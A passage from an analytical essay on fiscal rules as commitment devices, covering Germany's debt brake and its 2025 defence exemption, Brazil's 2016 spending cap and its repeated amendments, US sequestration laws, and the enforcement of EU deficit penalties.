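| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the debt brake | 50 | 40 | 33 | 16 |
| Defence exemption | 32 | 58 | 85 | 152 |
| Infrastructure and climate fund | 37 | 58 | 55 | 52 |
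| Armed Forces Fund | 24 | 26 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 182 | 204 | 220 |

The total for 2027 differs slightly from the sum of its parts because of rounding. Actual borrowing may be lower, since the federal government usually spends only 70 to 90 per cent of the investment it plans. In *Will the German debt brake be further loosened?*, written for Commerzbank, Solveen (2025) compares the government's plans at the time with the rules of early 2022. Under those plans, the government could take on €174 billion of new debt in 2026, of which the earlier rules would have allowed only about €36 billion.

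The Bundestag approved the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026. According to Euronews' *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn* (2026), the €210bn is slightly more than the government's draft proposed. The federal government borrowed close to that amount in 2021, during the pandemic, but this time it needed no emergency declaration.

However, the debt brake still constrains ordinary spending. Spending on everything except defence, investment and interest has to fall by 11 per cent between 2026 and 2030, before allowing for inflation. To close a €34 billion gap in the 2027 plan, the government cut housing and parental benefits, among other things. It also drew on reserves, moved emissions trading revenue out of the climate fund and postponed debt repayments.

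The infrastructure fund has its own weak safeguard. The government may use it only if at least 10 per cent of the core budget goes to investment, a condition meant to stop it from paying for old projects with new debt. Scheuermeyer notes that this condition applies only to the budget plan, so the government may fall short when it spends the money. The debt rule from before 2009 also applied only to the plan.

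### An unfinished reform

The new government of CDU/CSU and SPD had promised to go further. Its coalition agreement announced an expert commission on modernising the debt brake and legislation by the end of 2025 (quoted in Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner, *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse*, 2025). The commission began work only in September 2025. In April 2026 Reuters relayed a newspaper report that its members could not agree and that no reform would come before the next election (*Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance*, 2026). By July the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, was due to receive three proposals instead of one, according to ntv (*Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen*, 2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung reported the same month that the governing parties were also divided (*Schwarz-Rot*, 2026).

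The Bundesbank has proposed the most detailed plan for restoring a limit. It first proposed a reform in 2022 and updated it in March 2025. The updated version would have let the federal government run a structural deficit of up to 1.4 per cent of GDP while public debt was below 60 per cent of GDP, and up to 0.9 per cent otherwise. In either case, the plan would have reserved 0.9 percentage points for additional investment.

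The defence exemption made that proposal out of date within weeks. In *How the debt brake could be developed further*, the Bundesbank accepts the extra borrowing as "appropriate on a temporary basis", but calculates that the new rules would let debt rise towards 90 per cent of GDP by 2040 and later pass 100 per cent. Under the old rules it would have fallen well below 60 per cent. Its revised plan leaves the current limits in place until 2029. The threshold for the exemption would then rise from 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2030 to 4 per cent in 2035, so the government would have to pay for more of its defence spending without borrowing. A firm limit would apply again from 2036.

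The proposal would also drop compulsory repayment plans for emergency loans. The Bundesbank observes that these plans have "not proved particularly effective so far", since governments tend to postpone them. They were the part of the 2009 rule most exposed to time inconsistency and the least protected, because they require a future parliament to do something unpopular for the benefit of an earlier one, and a simple law can change the dates.

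### Collapse or lawful revision?

There is a good case that the debt brake collapsed. According to Dullien's *Reform der Schuldenbremse* (2026), only the cyclical adjustment and the emergency loans remain of the old rule. *Analyse zur Lage der Bundesfinanzen für die Beratungen zum Bundeshaushalt 2026*, by the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), describes the defence exemption as a weakening of the rule. The 2009 rule was meant to stop debt from rising as a share of the economy, and that share is now set to rise for decades. Parliament also changed the rule with a majority that voters had just taken away in an election.

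But the people who changed the debt brake followed the required procedure. They won two-thirds majorities in both chambers, had to make concessions to an opposition party, and defended the parliamentary session before the Constitutional Court. They changed the limit openly, whereas the climate fund manoeuvre had been an attempt to get around it. They also had serious reasons to act, since no one in 2009 had planned for a lasting threat from Russia and less reliable American protection. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change, not permanent.

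The two readings concern different promises. Germany kept its promise to change the limit only by a two-thirds vote, but not the promise most people took from the rule, that federal borrowing would stay low. The lawfulness of the vote does not help anyone who lent to Germany or planned a budget in reliance on that second promise. A commitment device is supposed to hold when the people in power want to do something else, so it should be judged by the second promise. By that measure, the debt brake held against a government with a simple majority in 2023 and 2024, but once parties with two-thirds of the seats wanted more room to borrow, they loosened it within two weeks of the plan's publication.

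The sequence also supports Seip's remark that politicians try to bind others, since the debt brake was most useful to whoever was out of office. In opposition, the CDU/CSU went to court to hold the government to the brake. When it was about to take office, it led the effort to loosen the rule. The reversal was not entirely opportunistic, since the party had already supported the Armed Forces Fund from opposition and the security situation had changed.

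The two-thirds requirement now protects the exemption as well. Narrowing it as the Bundesbank proposes would take another constitutional amendment, and the AfD and the Left together hold more than a third of the seats in the Bundestag. The economist Potrafke therefore argued in a statement to the Bundestag that the looser rules call for stricter supervision of budgets, which parliament could introduce by ordinary law.

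### Do hard amendment rules prevent amendments?

Germany's experience raises the question of how much protection a supermajority normally gives. An early study, the political scientist Donald Lutz's 1994 article *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, compared American states and a group of countries. It found that constitutions with harder amendment procedures changed less often, and that long constitutions changed more often than short ones.

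In 2015 Tom Ginsburg and James Melton challenged the first finding in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* They pointed out that researchers measure the difficulty of amendment in different ways and that the resulting country rankings do not agree well. A two-thirds vote may be nearly impossible where two hostile parties split the seats evenly, and easy where one party has 70 per cent. Ginsburg and Melton suggested looking instead at a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether changing the constitution is normal. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, and this predicted the rate of amendment better than the formal procedure did.

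Their result does not prove that procedures are useless. Past amendment rates may partly reflect things other than attitudes, such as how detailed a country's constitutions tend to be or how stable its politics is. Countries that expect to need changes may also choose easier procedures, which makes the procedure's effect hard to isolate. Counting amendments also gives a corrected phrase the same weight as the creation of a €500 billion fund.

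Still, the finding fits the German case. Germany has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949, although every change needed two-thirds of both chambers. Japan's 1947 constitution requires the same majorities and a referendum, and Japan has never amended it. The referendum explains some of the difference, but no Japanese government has even reached that stage. German parties were used to negotiating amendments with one another, and in 2022 they had already agreed on one to get around the debt brake. That habit was a better guide to what would happen in 2025 than the two-thirds requirement.

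## Repeated amendment: Brazil's constitutional spending cap

Brazil amends its constitution even more readily than Germany does. In December 2016, its Congress froze federal spending for twenty years through the 95th amendment to the 1988 constitution. Congress passed repeated exceptions between 2019 and 2022, and in 2023 it replaced the freeze with a looser rule outside the constitution. The pandemic explains some of the exceptions, but the cap would have been hard to keep even without a crisis, because pensions and other obligations kept growing under a fixed total.

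### What the cap limited

Federal spending before interest rose from 15 per cent of GDP in 2003 to 19.5 per cent in 2015, according to Phenomenal World's *The Politics of Fiscal Restraint* (2023). Fonseca, Vasconcelos and Leite point out that revenue growth slowed after 2010 and that revenue fell in real terms from 2013. In 2016 Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff, and her centre-right successor, Michel Temer, proposed the spending cap. A constitutional amendment needs three-fifths of each chamber in two rounds of voting, or 308 of 513 deputies and 49 of 81 senators. The Chamber of Deputies passed the cap by 359 votes to 116 in the second round. The Senate passed it by 53 to 16, Congresso em Foco (2016) reported.

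Congresso Nacional's *Emenda Constitucional nº 95* (2016) limited the primary spending of each branch of the federal government, meaning everything except interest and debt repayment. The limit for 2017 was the amount paid in 2016 plus 7.2 per cent, and each later limit was the previous year's limit plus inflation. Câmara dos Deputados' *Novo Regime Fiscal* (2016), a commentary by the lower house's budget office, gives the example of an agency that spent 100 in 2016 and could spend 107.2 in 2017. If inflation were then 4 per cent, its next limit would be 111.5, even if it had spent less than 107.2.

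Some spending stayed outside the cap, including election costs, capital for state-owned companies and most revenue that the federal government must share with states and municipalities. "Extraordinary credits" for urgent and unforeseeable needs, such as a war or a disaster, were also exempt and served as the escape clause.

A body that exceeded its limit could not raise pay, create posts or add new mandatory spending until it was back under the limit. If the executive exceeded its limit, it also could not grant new tax breaks. These penalties fell more on civil servants and firms that wanted tax breaks than on the ministers responsible. They were also hard to trigger, because the amendment barred Congress from passing a budget above the limit. A government could therefore run out of money for basic services without ever exceeding the limit and triggering the pay freeze.

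### A squeeze built into the rule

Most federal spending, including pensions, salaries and benefits, is required by law and tends to grow faster than inflation as the population ages. Suppose the cap is 100 in constant prices and mandatory spending starts at 90 and grows by 2 per cent a year. The amount left for everything else, such as roads, research grants and the running costs of universities, falls from 10 to less than 1 in five years.

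| Year | Mandatory spending | Left for everything else | Cut from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 91.8 | 8.2 | 18% |
| 2 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 22% |
| 3 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 29% |
| 4 | 97.4 | 2.6 | 43% |
| 5 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 75% |

In year 6, mandatory spending alone exceeds the cap. Although nothing has gone wrong in the economy, keeping to the cap has become harder every year, just as the temptation grew in the repeated game described earlier.

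The budget office's commentary shows that the squeeze was deliberate. If the economy grew 2 per cent a year and spending didn't grow, federal spending worth 20 per cent of GDP in 2016 would fall to about 13.5 per cent in 2036. The cap's supporters expected this pressure to force Congress to reform mandatory spending, above all pensions. Congress passed a pension reform in November 2019, but it only slowed the growth of pension spending.

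The amendment allowed the president to propose a different way of adjusting the limit, but only from the tenth year, 2026. In the example above, the money runs out in 2022, four years earlier.

### Seven amendments in four years

The first exception came in September 2019. The government was about to auction oil rights and wanted to share the proceeds with states and municipalities, and to settle a contract with the state oil company, Petrobras. Amendment 102 put both payments, about R$46 billion in all, outside the cap.

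In 2020 the government spent more than R$500 billion on the pandemic, mostly through extraordinary credits, which the cap's escape clause exempted as intended. Congress also passed a temporary "war budget" amendment that relaxed other budget rules, by 505 votes to 2 in the Chamber's first round. In August, Congress more than doubled the planned federal contribution to state and municipal schools, which was also exempt from the cap.

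Four more rounds of exceptions followed in 2021 and 2022.

| Amendment | Date | Stated reason | Extra room | Chamber vote, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | March 2021 | Cash aid in the pandemic's second wave | R$44 billion | 366–127 |
| 113 and 114 | December 2021 | Rising court-ordered payments; larger cash benefits | R$65 billion from a new inflation measure, plus postponed payments | 323–172 |
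| 123 | July 2022 | Emergency over fuel prices | R$41 billion | 469–17 |
| 126 | December 2022 | Benefits and public services in 2023 | R$145 billion, plus some investment | 331–163 |

Amendment 109 combined its exception with a promise of later discipline. It changed the trigger for the pay freeze to mandatory spending above 95 per cent of the total, a level a government could actually reach. It also wrote a permanent procedure for national calamities into the constitution.

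The amendments of December 2021 concerned *precatórios*, debts the government owes after losing court cases. The bill for 2022 was about R$89 billion. Amendment 114 limited payments to their 2016 level plus inflation, which came to R$43.7 billion according to *As implicações fiscais da PEC dos precatórios*, a note from the IFI, the Senate's budget watchdog. The remaining creditors had to wait or accept a 40 per cent loss for earlier payment. The limit was closer to evasion than to saving, because the government still owed the money.

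Amendment 113 adjusted the cap by inflation from January to December instead of the twelve months to June. Prices were rising quickly in late 2021, so the later period gave a higher limit. *Constitutional Amendment of the Public Expenditure Cap*, an encyclopedia article, puts the gain in the 2022 budget at R$65 billion.

The July 2022 amendment came less than three months before a presidential election. It raised the main cash benefit from R$400 to R$600 a month and added payments for lorry and taxi drivers, all until December. Brazilian law restricts new benefits in an election year, so the amendment declared a state of emergency.

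### How each exception made the next one cheaper

Jair Bolsonaro had won the presidency in 2018 promising fiscal discipline, with Paulo Guedes, a pro-market economist, as his future economy minister. Every exception to the cap up to July 2022 passed under his government. When Guedes accepted a breach of the cap in October 2021, four senior Treasury officials resigned. The Brazilian Report declared the cap "dead" and noted that part of the new money would preserve about R$20 billion in grants that legislators direct to their own constituencies. The amendment passed its first round in the Chamber with 312 votes, four more than it needed.

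Eight months later, the election-year exception passed almost unanimously, with no comparable resignations. Opposition deputies who had fought the 2021 amendment did not want to vote against cash for poor families just before an election. By then, another breach could also do little more damage to the cap's credibility.

The temporary benefits then became a reason for the next amendment. The government's draft budget for 2023 funded an average benefit of only R$405, although both leading candidates had promised to keep paying R$600. It also cut the programme that supplies free medicines by about 60 per cent. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the election and sought an amendment before taking office. A Gazeta do Amapá's *Após mudanças, Senado aprova PEC do estouro em 1º turno* reported that the final text kept the R$145 billion increase approved in the Senate.

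Amending the cap did not get easier every time. The vote on this transition amendment was much closer than the one in July, and many members of Bolsonaro's party, which had supported the earlier exceptions, voted against it. Like the German conservatives, they defended the limit more firmly when it restrained their rivals.

Amendment 126 also required the new president to propose a replacement for the cap by the end of August 2023, and the cap would lapse once the replacement became law. The law professor Regis Fernandes de Oliveira discusses this provision under the heading "The end of the cap" (Oliveira (2023), in *Emenda Constitucional nº 126/21.12.2022*).

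### What the cap achieved

The case for the cap rests mainly on its first three years. Federal primary spending stayed close to 19.5 per cent of GDP from 2016 to 2019, after more than a decade of growth. The central bank cut its interest rate from 14.25 per cent in October 2016 to 4.5 per cent at the end of 2019, and cheaper borrowing helps a government with large debts. Supporters argue that lenders accepted lower rates because they expected the limit to hold.

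That explanation is hard to separate from the recession. Output had fallen by about 7 per cent in 2015 and 2016, and inflation dropped from over 10 per cent in 2015 to under 3 per cent in 2017. The central bank would have cut its rate a good deal without any cap. Nascimento and Venturini (2025), in *Understanding the new fiscal framework*, suggest that the cap may explain why federal debt fell relative to GDP from 2020. But the pandemic had just pushed debt up, and high inflation in 2021 reduced it relative to GDP. The budget also showed a surplus in 2022, though it would have been much smaller if the government had paid its court debts in full.

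Critics say the cap pushed out federal investment, which roughly halved as a share of GDP between 2016 and 2021. The cap also froze the constitutional minimums for health and education in real terms. Before the cap, the health minimum was 15 per cent of net federal revenue. If revenue grew by 3 per cent a year in real terms, that rule would raise the minimum by about a third in ten years, while the cap would keep it unchanged. Governments could spend more than the minimum, but only by cutting something else.

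The cap controlled total spending fairly well for a few years, but it left the choice of cuts to legislators, who had the strongest reasons to avoid the hard ones. The cap allowed Congress to cut tax breaks or high judicial salaries before investment. But when money runs short, postponing a road is easier than reducing a pension, and legislators protected their own grants.

### A looser rule in ordinary law

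The replacement, Complementary Law 200, took effect in August 2023. It limits annual spending growth to 70 per cent of real revenue growth, with a floor of 0.6 per cent and a ceiling of 2.5 per cent. If revenue grows by 3 per cent, spending can grow by 2.1 per cent. If revenue grows by 5 per cent, the formula gives 3.5 per cent, but the ceiling reduces it to 2.5 per cent.

The law adds an annual target for the primary balance (revenue minus non-interest spending), with a tolerance of 0.25 per cent of GDP on either side. If the government misses the band, the 70 per cent limit falls to 50 per cent and limits on new mandatory spending apply. After two misses in a row, it must also stop most hiring.

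A complementary law needs the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators, while a constitutional amendment needs 308 and 49. The Wilson Center's *Government Unveils Ambitious New Fiscal Framework* reports that the speaker of the Chamber still wanted 308 votes for the bill. It received 372. Phenomenal World considers the lower threshold an advantage because governments can adapt the rule when conditions change. Congress had changed the cap despite the higher threshold for amendments, though that threshold had made each change slower and more visible.

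The budget guidelines for 2024 envisaged a surplus of R$130.8 billion in 2026, about 1 per cent of GDP. In 2024 the government lowered that to 0.25 per cent. The target is now R$34.3 billion, but any result down to zero counts as compliance.

Meanwhile, exclusions from the target have grown. The 2023 law forbids the annual budget guidelines to exclude any primary spending, but exclusions have come by other routes. In November 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the limit on court-ordered payments, and the government paid off a backlog of more than R$90 billion. The ruling also allowed the government to leave much of the later cost out of the target until 2026. *Lula's Fiscal Cage* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports an official deficit for 2024 of 0.09 per cent of GDP, which was inside the band. With the excluded spending, much of it relief for severe floods in the south, the deficit was about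 0.36 per cent.

On 24 November 2026 Lula signed Complementary Law 239, which takes up to R$10.5 billion of diesel subsidies out of that year's target. Macia (2026), in *Governo libera R$ 3,4 bilhões após lista de exceções à meta fiscal*, reports that total exclusions rose from R$67.3 billion to R$77 billion, of which R$53.5 billion was court-ordered payments. The same day, the government released R$3.4 billion of spending it had been holding back, although its forecast deficit had grown from R$80.9 billion to R$89.3 billion since September. In billions of reais, its forecast for 2026 is

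89.3 (deficit) − 12.3 (spending still withheld to meet the target) − 77.0 (exclusions) = 0,

exactly the bottom of the permitted band. Brazil expects to comply with a rule that asks for a surplus while running a deficit of R$77 billion.

Like Amendment 109, the new law combines an immediate exception with later restraint. It is meant to improve the 2027 budget by about R$50 billion, partly by doubling an across-the-board cut in tax benefits to 20 per cent, according to Terra's *Lula sanciona sem vetos projeto de ajuste fiscal de R$ 50 bi* (2026). *Brazil Signs Fiscal Law With Spending Cap* (Silva, 2026) reports that the law also limits real spending growth to 2 per cent in years of fiscal strain.

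The squeeze has returned in a milder form because the health and education minimums again rise in line with revenue, while total spending rises by at most 70 per cent as much in ordinary years. In December 2024 Congress amended the constitution to slow some mandatory spending, and a related law applied the same 2.5 per cent ceiling to increases in the minimum wage, which sets the level of many benefits. Less than two years later, Terra's *Contenção de gastos cai para R$ 12,6 bilhões após pacote fiscal* (2026) reported that the government was preparing another constitutional amendment to relieve pressure on the budget.

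## Automatic penalties: US deficit targets and EU budget rules

Brazil's spending cap included a pay freeze for any branch of government that exceeded it. The United States and the European Union have relied far more heavily on automatic penalties like this. If a rule ties a specific cut or fine to a published number, nobody should be able to overlook a breach.

### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets

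The US federal deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, or 5.1 per cent of GDP, and President Ronald Reagan and Congress could not agree on how to reduce it. That December they enacted a law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, after its three Senate sponsors. It set a lower deficit target for each year until 1991, when the deficit was supposed to reach zero. The law did not itself cut any spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

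Each August, budget officials estimated the deficit for the fiscal year starting on 1 October. If the estimate was more than $10 billion above the target, the president had to order a sequester, a spending cut big enough to remove the whole excess. Half of the cut came from defence and half from other programmes, and most programmes within each half lost the same percentage. Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and several other programmes were exempt. Congress could suspend the targets in a war or a recession.

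Senator Phil Gramm said later that the sponsors wanted to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action", and never wanted the cuts to happen.

The law originally left the final calculation to the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency. In July 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, that an official whom Congress could remove had no power to trigger cuts by the president. Congress then voted for that year's cut itself. The estimated deficit was $48.6 billion above the target, but the law had limited the first cut to $11.7 billion.

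By 1987 the deficit expected for 1988 was more than $50 billion above the $108 billion target. In September Congress raised the target to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993. The same law gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), who works for the president, the power to trigger the automatic spending cuts.

The table compares the targets with the deficits in FRED's *Federal Surplus or Deficit* series. The figures for the cuts come from Keith (2000), *The Sequestration Process and Across-the-Board Spending Cuts for FY2000*. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

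| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit | Cut ordered | Cut that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 221.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 149.7 | none | |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.2 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.6 | none | |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221.0 | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269.2 | over 80 | 0 |

The government missed every target, including the easier ones it set in 1987. One reason was that the penalty depended on a forecast, and nobody had to make up the difference if the forecast was wrong. For 1989, OMB's estimate was $0.5 billion below the level that would have triggered a cut, but the actual deficit was about $7 billion above that level. For 1990, the final estimate was $116 billion, but the deficit was $221 billion, partly because of a recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks.

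Forecasts were also easy to manipulate. Suppose the estimated deficit is $150 billion and the trigger for automatic cuts is $146 billion. If the government delays a $3 billion payment until the following year and sells $2 billion of assets, the estimate falls to $145 billion and there is no cut. But the delayed payment adds $3 billion to the next year's deficit. The Los Angeles Times (1989) called such methods a "fiscal shell game". Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, complained that politicians were using it as "a shield to hide behind".

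The threat did produce a deal in 1987. Reagan ordered a $20 billion cut on 20 October, the day after a stock market crash. A month later he and congressional leaders agreed on a plan to save about $30 billion in the first year, and in December Congress cancelled the cut. The sponsors had hoped for this result, though the crash had given both sides another reason to agree.

### A cut too large to make

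In August 1990 the Congressional Budget Office (1990) calculated that meeting the 1991 target would require cuts of 41.8 per cent in defence programmes and 38 per cent in others. OMB's final deficit estimate in October was a little lower, at $147.3 billion. Reaching the $64 billion target from there meant cutting about $41.7 billion each from defence and other programmes, or 34.7 per cent of the defence spending subject to the cuts and 31.6 per cent of the other spending subject to them.

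Those percentages imply that the cut would have fallen on roughly

41.7 / 0.347 + 41.7 / 0.316 = $252 billion

of spending, out of a total budget of about $1.3 trillion. By protecting the most popular programmes, Congress had made the penalty much harsher for everything else. The United States was also sending troops to the Persian Gulf at the time.

President George H. W. Bush issued the order, but Congress repeatedly postponed it. On 5 November Bush signed a law that cancelled it and adopted about $500 billion of deficit reduction over five years. The threat had again helped produce an agreement, but Congress had also shown that it would not let a very large penalty take effect.

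GAO's *Budget Issues* (1991), a study by Congress's audit agency, found that the smaller cut that survived in 1990 barely affected the five civilian agencies examined, partly because their budgets had grown.

The 1990 law replaced the deficit targets with limits on the spending that Congress approves each year. It also introduced a pay-as-you-go rule, which required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. A recession could no longer trigger a penalty, because penalties now depended only on the laws Congress passed. That made the rules easier to follow, and spending stayed within the limits for most of the 1990s.

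But Congress still controlled the penalties. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, lists only two cuts under the new rules, both for 1991 and both accidental. A drafting error caused the first, worth $191 million, and Congress reversed it. The second, which remained in effect, took $13 from every million dollars of domestic spending that it covered. From 2000 onwards, Congress passed special laws to prevent larger cuts, and in December 2002 it wiped out the remaining pay-as-you-go balances.

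### The penalty both parties were supposed to hate

Congress tried again in August 2011, during a dispute over raising the federal debt limit. The Budget Control Act set separate limits on defence and other annual spending until 2021. It also required a committee of members from both parties to find at least $1.5 trillion of deficit reduction over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of reductions, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013 and fall equally on defence and other programmes.

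The committee failed in November 2011. President Barack Obama promised to veto any attempt to cancel the cuts, saying there would be "no easy off ramps on this one" (Washington Examiner, *President Obama on the sequester cuts*). By February 2013 he was warning that border agents would lose hours and teachers would lose their jobs. He said Congress had made the cuts "so unattractive and unappealing" that the parties would find something better (White House, 2013). Cuts of $85 billion began on 1 March, PBS NewsHour reported.

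A penalty like this forces a deal only if everyone whose vote is needed dislikes the penalty more than the deal. Suppose the automatic cuts would do each party 10 units of political harm, while the deal would do 8 to Democrats and 12 to Republicans. Republicans will then allow the cuts. Obama wanted any agreement to close tax loopholes, and many Republicans thought higher taxes were worse than spending cuts, even cuts to defence.

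The parties could also avoid the hard choices altogether by agreeing to soften the penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists the main laws that did so, and its study *The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019* adds up the increases.

| Law | Fiscal years | Relief, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 | 2013 | 24 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014–15 | 63 |
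| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016–17 | 80 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018–19 | 296 |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020–21 | 322 |

Each change needed a majority in the House of Representatives, normally 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. But Congress usually needs the same votes to pass a budget, so the limits added almost no extra obstacle once the parties wanted to spend more. The 2013 and 2015 laws raised the defence and non-defence limits by equal amounts, which gave both parties a reason to vote for them. Congress and the president could also exempt any amount of money from the limits by labelling it as war or emergency spending.

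The 2013 cuts took effect because the parties disagreed about what should replace them. Removing an automatic penalty requires an agreement, so the penalty is weakest when the parties agree to break the rule, which is when a limit on spending is most needed.

### What restraint remained

The 2018 limits were still $44 billion below what spending would have been had it only kept up with inflation since 2011, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*. The original limits and the automatic cuts together would have lowered spending by $187 billion, and the 2018 law restored $143 billion of that.

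Annual spending fell by almost 17 per cent after inflation between 2011 and 2018, according to testimony published by the Senate Budget Committee. The limits caused only part of the fall, because much of it came from the end of large wars and of the stimulus spending that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

The automatic cuts to mandatory spending, which does not need annual approval, have lasted much better. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Sequester of Mandatory* found that the government has made them in full every year since 2013. They exempt Social Security and Medicaid and take at most 2 per cent from Medicare. Congress has repeatedly extended them, first beyond 2021 and then to 2029, and counted the future savings against extra current spending. Legis1, a website that covers legislation, gives the current end date as 2033. In Telser's terms, this penalty has come closer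 to being self-enforcing, because legislators have a reason to keep it.

Congress brought back the pay-as-you-go rule in 2010 and has never allowed its penalty to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* reports that by 2025 Congress had excluded almost $7.83 trillion of costs from the rule's ten-year account and deleted a further $6.85 trillion.

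*OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, estimates that the tax and spending law of July 2025 should have triggered automatic cuts of up to $200 billion. Lynch (2026) notes that Congress reset the PAYGO scorecards to zero that November, as it had in December 2024.

### Fines that European finance ministers had to approve

The euro gave European governments a different reason to limit one another's borrowing. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006) explain in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* that a government that borrows too much in a currency union shares the resulting inflation and higher interest rates with the other members. Suppose extra borrowing is worth 5 to one country and costs the whole union 20, of which that country bears a fifth. The country borrows because it gains 5 and loses 4, but the union as a whole is worse off by 15.

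The EU therefore limited annual deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and public debt to 60 per cent. Theo Waigel, Germany's finance minister, had wanted automatic fines, but other governments refused to give up control. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a euro country that ignored repeated warnings had to make a deposit, which would normally become a fine if the deficit was still too high two years later. As a percentage of GDP, the first deposit was

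0.2 + 0.1 × (deficit − 3),

up to a maximum of 0.5. A country with a deficit of 4 per cent would have to pay 0.3 per cent of its GDP. For Germany in 2003 that was more than €6 billion.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended each step, but the finance ministers had to approve it. Germany and France both had deficits of about 4 per cent in 2003, and the Commission asked for a formal notice against each, the last stage before sanctions. The ministers met on 25 November. At this stage each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The recommendations failed to win enough votes, and the ministers put both procedures on hold. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. Italy and Portugal, which had budget problems of their own, supported France and Germany.

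The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to suspend the procedures, because they had not followed the steps set out in the treaty and the pact. But it held that their failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations was not a decision it could annul, so it could not make them punish anyone.

In 2005 the governments rewrote the pact. Previously, a recession normally excused a deficit above the limit only if the economy shrank by at least 2 per cent in a year. Under the new version, any fall in output or a long period of very slow growth could excuse one, and countries had more time to correct it. Supporters argued, reasonably, that the old pact had demanded cuts in a slump, when they do most harm, but the governments changed it only after the two largest euro countries had broken the rule.

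In both the United States and the EU, the people facing the supposedly automatic penalties could vote to stop them. Congress could cancel cuts to its own programmes. European ministers judged one another, and a minister who voted for a fine one year might need leniency the next.

### Reversing the vote

After the euro debt crisis, the EU tried to solve this problem by changing what happened if ministers did nothing. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine on a euro country would take effect unless a qualified majority of the ministers voted to stop it within ten days.

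The first serious test came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Spain's had been 5.1 per cent of GDP in 2015 and Portugal's 4.4 per cent. The standard fine was 0.2 per cent of GDP, about €2 billion for Spain and just under €0.4 billion for Portugal. But the rules allowed the Commission to recommend a reduction. It proposed fines of zero, and the ministers accepted this in August.

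The reversed vote made no difference, because the Commission decided not to ask for money. Spain's unemployment rate was about 20 per cent, both governments had already made painful cuts, and a fine would have made their deficits larger. The Commission would not have had to pay the fine, so the kind of self-interest that influenced the ministers in 2003 does not fully explain its decision. Halac and Yared's problem also applied, since the penalty would have hurt people the rule was supposed to protect.

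The EU suspended the spending limits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and kept them suspended until the end of 2023. A revised pact took effect in 2024. It sets each country a path for government spending and reduces the fine to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, in the hope that a smaller penalty will be easier to impose.

In 2025 the EU used the pact's national escape clause, which lets a country exceed its spending path in exceptional circumstances, to allow extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reports that in 2026 the EU extended the exemption to measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, worth up to 0.3 per cent of GDP a year within the same ceiling.

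Eighteen countries had activated the escape clause by late October 2026 (Heimberger, 2026, *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*). On 9 November ministers approved Italy's request too. Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said the clause allowed more defence spending while Italy respected its recommended spending path (Di Capua, 2026, *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*). This is possible because the extra spending does not count as a breach.

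There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since Russia's war is a real emergency that no single EU country caused, and the clause has a ceiling and an end date, unlike Germany's exemption for defence. But by the time ministers considered Italy's request, two-thirds of the EU's 27 members were using it. Heimberger expects that ending the exemption after 2028 will put pressure on social protection, which makes up about 40 per cent of government spending in the EU. The finance ministers who decide whether to end it will also be able to change the rules. On the day Italy won approval, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said compliance was "imperative" for the credibility of the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (2026).

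### Meeting the limit on paper

A government can also avoid the penalty by making its deficit look smaller. To look for signs of this, Von Hagen and Wolff compared reported deficits with increases in debt in the 15 countries that were then EU members. If a government's debt rises by €40 billion in a year and its reported deficit is €25 billion, something else added €15 billion to the debt. Economists call this difference a stock-flow adjustment.

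Some of these differences have legitimate causes. A government may borrow to build up a pension fund, or a falling currency may make its foreign debt larger. Over time most should cancel out. But a government can also put €10 billion into a state railway and record it as an investment in shares, which adds to the debt but not to the deficit. If the railway then uses the money to cover its losses, the government has paid for ordinary public spending without reporting it as spending.

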